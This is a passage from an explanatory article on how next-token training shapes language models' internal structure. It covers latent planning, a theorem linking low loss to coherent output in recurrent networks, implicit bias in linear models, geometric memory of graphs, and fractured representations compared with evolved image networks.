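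A similar conflict appears when developers add loss terms for later tokens to make the model prepare for them, rather than relying on next-token training alone. In *LightMTP* (2026), making later tokens easier to read from the last layer eventually made next-token prediction worse at the model size tested.

### Planning that helps the next token

Information about a later word can help a model predict the next word, so its presence isn't always evidence of pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped to produce "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed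 made it much more likely. The diagonal terms are enough to train this kind of planning, because it lowers the loss on the next token.

The ability grew with model size. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Longer plans were rarer. When completing rhyming couplets, the larger models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

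How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its data. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded positions further ahead. A model may also encode information without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in three model families, information suitable for planning became readable at line breaks as models grew, but the information there affected later output only in Gemma-3-27B.

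### From a failed test to a lower loss

Myopic training measures how later losses shape earlier computation. Cao and Vempala answer a different question for recurrent networks, which is how coherent a model's longer output must be once its next-token loss is low. Their argument uses a *distinguisher*, a test that takes an opening and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage α is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for real ones, averaged over openings from real text.

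Consider a block of two coin flips. In real text the flips always match, so HH and TT each have probability 0.5. The model treats the flips as independent and gives all four pairs a probability of 0.25. A test that outputs 1 when the flips differ does so for half of the model's pairs and none of the real ones, so α = 0.5. The proof converts this flaw into a better predictor:

1. Multiply the model's probability for every continuation that the test flags by e^(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. HH rises from 0.25 to 0.311, which lowers the loss on a real pair from 1.386 to 1.167. For a whole text, Cao and Vempala apply this to separate blocks of k tokens and prove that the average loss per token falls by at least α²/4k.
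2. Convert the new block probabilities into next-token probabilities. After one H, the probability of another rises from 0.5 to 0.62. In general, this means summing over every possible continuation of k tokens.
3. Build a larger network that performs this calculation, using the old network and the test as parts. Including two full copies of the old network would double its size each time. Cao and Vempala instead duplicate only its working memory, so after j such additions the size grows only in proportion to j².
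4. Compare the lowest possible loss at one size with the lowest at the next. If the difference is below ε²/4k, no test within the size limit has an advantage above ε over the smaller model. If one did, building it into the network would have lowered the loss by more than that.

Nobody has to find the test or even know that it exists. Minimising the loss at both sizes is enough.

### The role of model size

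The guarantee can fail at a particular size if a slightly larger network could do much better, but this can't happen at many sizes. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens gives a loss of ln V, and the loss can't fall below zero, so at most 4k ln V/ε² steps in size can each lower it by ε²/4k. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range with ten times as many steps. The first comparison is then enough with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the procedure moves to larger sizes until the improvement is small.

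The required network size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, so halving ε makes the required network 16 times as large. The size doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the constants are large. For a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests with up to 100 nodes, the formula in the proof gives starting sizes of roughly 14 billion to 1.7 trillion nodes.

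The time bound is much worse, because the number of internal steps can grow exponentially with k. This is probably unavoidable for some texts. If each text consists of a large number followed by its prime factors, a small test can check the factors by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime, but computer scientists believe that finding them is intractable.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss among all networks of the chosen size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The proof shows that a better network exists at the next size up, but not that a path of decreasing loss leads to it. The theorem also concerns the total loss over all positions, so it wouldn't cover a network that minimised only the diagonal part.

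The result applies only to recurrent networks. Reweighting improves any language model that fails a test, but implementing the improved model in a slightly larger network relies on how recurrent networks store and update their state. Transformers would need a separate construction.

With ε = 0.1, up to 10% of a successful minimiser's k-token continuations could still contain an error that never occurs in real text. An error that only a large test can detect could be even more common.

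Every test in the theorem takes only text as input, so two networks that assign the same probabilities pass or fail the same tests, even if their internal computations differ. The network in the proof steps through every possible continuation before each prediction, but the theorem doesn't require the trained network to do this, to pre-cache anything or to store a belief state.

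## Different internal structures behind the same outputs

Two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, but gradient descent may still reach one kind of network much more often than another. Researchers call such a tendency an *implicit bias* because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective. In the two-parameter model with the loss ½(uv − 1)², for example, gradient flow from small positive values ends near (1, 1), the perfect solution with the smallest parameters.

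### An exact result for a linear model

Thrampoulidis gave the first exact account of implicit bias in next-token prediction, for a heavily simplified language model. Each context (the text before the token to predict) has a fixed vector of d numbers, and training adjusts only the matrix W that turns this vector into a score for every token. To approach the lowest possible loss, W has to do two things:

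- For tokens that do follow a context in the training text, the difference between their scores must equal the logarithm of their frequency ratio. If "doctor" follows three times as often as "lawyer", its score must be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher.
- Tokens that never follow the context need a probability as close to zero as possible, so their scores have to keep falling further behind.

If d is greater than the number of distinct contexts and the context vectors are linearly independent, W can grow in infinitely many directions that achieve the second goal. By the theorem, when gradient descent uses a small, constant step size, the part of W that sets the frequency ratios converges to a unique finite solution. The rest grows forever, and its direction approaches one of those many directions, the *max-margin direction*. For a matrix of fixed size in a given direction, the margin is the smallest lead,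 over all contexts, that a token seen after a context has over one never seen there.

For example, suppose context A has the vector (2, 0) and always precedes "doctor", while context B has the vector (0, 1) and always precedes "lawyer". If these are the only two tokens, the weights for "doctor" minus those for "lawyer" can be written as (a, −b). The correct token's logit then leads by 2a after A and by b after B. The loss goes to zero as long as both leads keep growing, whatever the ratio between them. For a given size of the weights, the smaller lead is largest when 2a = b, so gradient descent approaches a ratio of a to b of 1 to 2.

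Training favours this direction because the smallest lead, r, eventually determines most of the remaining loss, which shrinks roughly like e⁻ʳ. Thrampoulidis also proved that minimising the loss under a limit on the size of W, then gradually raising the limit, leads to the same direction. The implicit bias here therefore has the same effect as an explicit preference for small weights.

It also organises the word vectors, which are the rows of W. In a small example with three contexts and five words, a word that followed only one context ended up with a vector almost parallel to that context's. The other words each followed two contexts, and their vectors lay between those contexts' vectors. The growing part of W depends on which words follow which contexts, not on how often they do. Other arrangements would approach the same loss, so this one is a by-product.

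Most of this doesn't carry over to deep networks. A real language model learns its context vectors, which contain the internal structure in question. The theorem holds them fixed, which makes the loss convex, so every starting point leads to the same direction. The condition on d is also unrealistic, since language models have thousands of dimensions but far more contexts. The theorem covers plain gradient descent rather than optimisers like Adam, and it describes a limit that training approaches very slowly. In the example, the leads grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling them requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

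### A lookup table or a map

What happens when the vectors can move? Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. Given the name of a node, the network has to predict a neighbour. It can store the answers in two ways:

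- In a *lookup table*, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W stores which pairs are connected. The score for v after u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v).
- In a *map*, which the paper calls geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the graph. The score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), and nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors.

A harder task distinguishes a lookup table from a map. Given the last node of a path, the network has to name the first node after the root. With a lookup table, it has to trace the path back one lookup at a time. If training rewards only the final answer, gradient descent gets almost no signal until the whole chain of lookups works. With a map, the network only has to find the root's neighbour whose vector is most similar to that of the last node.

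Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on all the edges and 75% of the paths, and the path-finding loss included only that first node. Accuracy on the remaining paths reached up to 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The result held for transformers and for Mamba, a sequence model without attention. Such models fail on tiny graphs when the edges are in the prompt instead of the weights.

The map also formed when the researchers trained models on edges alone. The vector for a path's last node was closer to the vector for that path's first node than to those for the first nodes of other paths, although no training example contained both nodes. These models could then learn to find paths with a little more training.

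### Explanations that fail

The map formed without any path-finding examples, so path-finding can't be what produces it. Lack of room for a lookup table doesn't explain it either, because on small graphs the network still memorised every edge when its node vectors were random and frozen and only a single layer on top of them was trained. The map also formed in wide networks without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), two common ways of discouraging memorisation.

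The lookup table is also no harder to find than the map. On a tiny graph of this type, finding the lookup table took 2 training steps, while finding the map took about 100.

The last candidate explanation is that a map is simpler than a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that for sparse graphs a lookup table is at most twice as large as a map, measured in bits or parameter size, and sometimes the same size. This is their least conclusive argument against an explanation, because a factor of two could still matter to a procedure that favours small weights, as gradient descent does in Thrampoulidis's model. They concede that a subtler measure of complexity might explain the preference for a map.

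### A tendency towards slow variation

The researchers trained a simpler model to see where the map comes from. It consists only of node vectors and scores each pair by Φ(u) · Φ(v). It resembles Node2Vec, a standard method for turning graphs into vectors, and can't store an ordinary lookup table. Although it had 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes, it used only a few by the end of training. These matched the leading eigenvectors of the graph's negative Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges. Each such eigenvector assigns a number to every node, and these numbers change as slowly as possible along the edges.

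For a root R with two paths of three nodes each, the slowest-varying eigenvector (apart from the one that is the same everywhere) is:

| A3 | A2 | A1 | R | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

No edge connects A3 to A1, but both have positive values because A2 links them. Multiplying A3's value by those of the root's two neighbours gives 0.42 for A1 and −0.42 for B1, so a single comparison identifies A1 as the start of the path to A3.

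In these experiments, the node vectors gradually lost their fast-varying components, while the model's prediction errors changed until they no longer altered the slow-varying ones. The gradient then fell to zero and the map stayed in place. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only partly proved this. Their analysis also can't explain why a transformer that has already formed a lookup table then builds a map, because the simple model has no lookup table to replace. The transformers' maps were less tidy, and the researchers suspect this is because transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

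The loss does reward one part of the geometry. A pure map gives every node a high score as its own neighbour, because Φ(u) · Φ(u) is large, and this is wrong in a graph without self-loops. Deeper networks can correct this error with components that alternate in sign along a path. In experiments that added self-loops to the data, these components usually disappeared. Nobody has found a comparable reward for the slow components that make path-finding easy.

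### Perfect memory without a map

Some networks memorise a graph and never form a recognisable map. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers on 60-node graphs until the networks predicted a valid next node more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the networks' internal vectors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

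| Graph | Trained on single steps | Trained on eight-node walks |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Three connections per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world (mostly local links, some long ones) | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to interchangeable nodes. Every node in a cycle plays the same role, so the task does little to favour one arrangement over another.

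The spectral account may explain part of this. The edges in the cycles and chains ran one way, so each node had at most one successor and one predecessor. The matrix of such edges has no dominant directions for a spectral tendency to favour. However, Reddy and colleagues report the same pattern with two-way edges. In that case, alternating components might have hidden the order, because they place neighbours far apart and the test used plain distances.

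A map can also save space when facts have more in common. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies facts that link many subjects to a shared set of attributes, and proves that a one-layer transformer can store them in vectors whose width grows only logarithmically. Each subject's vector combines the vectors of its attributes, and a feedforward network selects the one being queried. Gradient descent found solutions of this kind, so saving space may explain why a narrow network would store facts geometrically, though it does not explain why the wide networks above did.

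A network can therefore memorise its data without forming a map. The map looks like a by-product when training covers only edges, but it becomes useful once the network has to find paths.

### One skull, two networks

In the graph experiments, gradient descent produced more organisation than the task needed, but it can also produce far less than is possible. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that output the same picture but were found by different searches.

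One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of variations. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network whose picture was a skull and rewrote it in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

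The inputs are pixel positions, so we can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network had no symmetric neurons before the output layer, and many of its neurons showed irregular patterns unlike any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

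Changing one weight at a time made the difference visible in the output. Some changes to the evolved network widened the skull's mouth or closed one eye, while every change to the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

A simpler example shows why the loss can't distinguish the two structures. Let b(z) be a symmetric bump that is zero for |z| > ½, and let the target picture have two eyes, at x = −1 and x = 1. One network computes A · b(|x| − 1), and another computes A₁ · b(x − 1) + A₂ · b(x + 1). If A, A₁ and A₂ all equal 1, both networks produce the same picture and have zero loss. Raising A to 1.2 brightens both eyes, but raising A₁ brightens only the eye at x = 1.

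Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was symmetric in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones. They looked at the main directions in which its activity varied and changed its weights in random directions, and the network still looked fractured.

### Why the two searches differ

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters most. Symmetry appeared in the skull image's ancestors long before anything like a face, so later features built on it. The network trained by gradient descent was instead fitted to the finished image from the start. Earlier work supports this explanation to some extent, because NEAT itself produced much larger networks when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target.

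But the comparison changes several things at once, including the search algorithm, the growth of the network and the human choices. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports its own version of the experiment, with vision-language models in place of the human visitors, and names the search algorithm and network growth as confounds in it. Its skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one but not as neatly divided into parts as the original.

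Wiring and depth also affect a network's internal structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. In the evolved networks, between 57% and 86% of the weights passed, depending on the picture. The best gradient-trained networks reached 18% to 28%, and only after the researchers had repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest. For each picture, this share peaked at a particular depth. So gradient descent doesn't always produce a fully fractured network, but none of the gradient-trained networks came close to the evolved ones.

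A difference in inputs may explain why gradient descent organises a graph but not a skull. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a token has no features of its own, so its vector has to come from the tokens it occurs with. Each edge affects the vectors of two nodes, and a chain of edges can align nodes that never appear together. The image network's inputs are fixed coordinates, and nothing in its training data links a pixel to its mirror image, which may be why the network doesn't use the skull's symmetry.

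### From small image networks to language models

One objection is that a network that draws one skull is a poor model for how a language model learns. Its training data included every pixel, so it never had to predict anything new and didn't need a rule that covers both sides. In a language model's training data, the same regularities appear in many contexts, and sharing a mechanism across those contexts frees capacity for other predictions.

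Kumar and colleagues reply that the whole picture corresponds to everything a language model can answer, and that training data will always be sparse at the edge of human knowledge. They also point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They acknowledge that more data may have unified the separate mechanisms, or may only have covered the gaps between them. These examples are weak evidence, because a single mechanism for addition could also fail if it received the wrong inputs.

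Adding such structure on purpose gives better evidence that it matters. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer to compress a network's internal activity, and added its reconstruction error to the network's loss. This rewards regular activity, which is easier to compress. In a network that draws a butterfly, more neurons became symmetric and the picture stayed nearly the same, although the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate and the results varied with the random start. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks with this kind of organisation retain more of what they have learned when they are then trained on something else.

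Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer on next-token prediction, using division problems modulo 97 with the answer as the next token. The training set was half of the 9,312 problems. An ordinary run with weight decay learned these in under 1,000 steps, but the median run took 98,000 steps to solve the other half. Applying the extra loss term to the attention weights reduced the median to 8,000. Without weight decay, the extra term reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the term never solved the unseen problems.

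Once a model has memorised its training problems, the prediction loss puts little pressure on it to learn the general rule. Here, an imposed preference for regularity supplied that pressure. But part of the benefit may come from any tight restriction on the network's activity, since an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 in one set-up.
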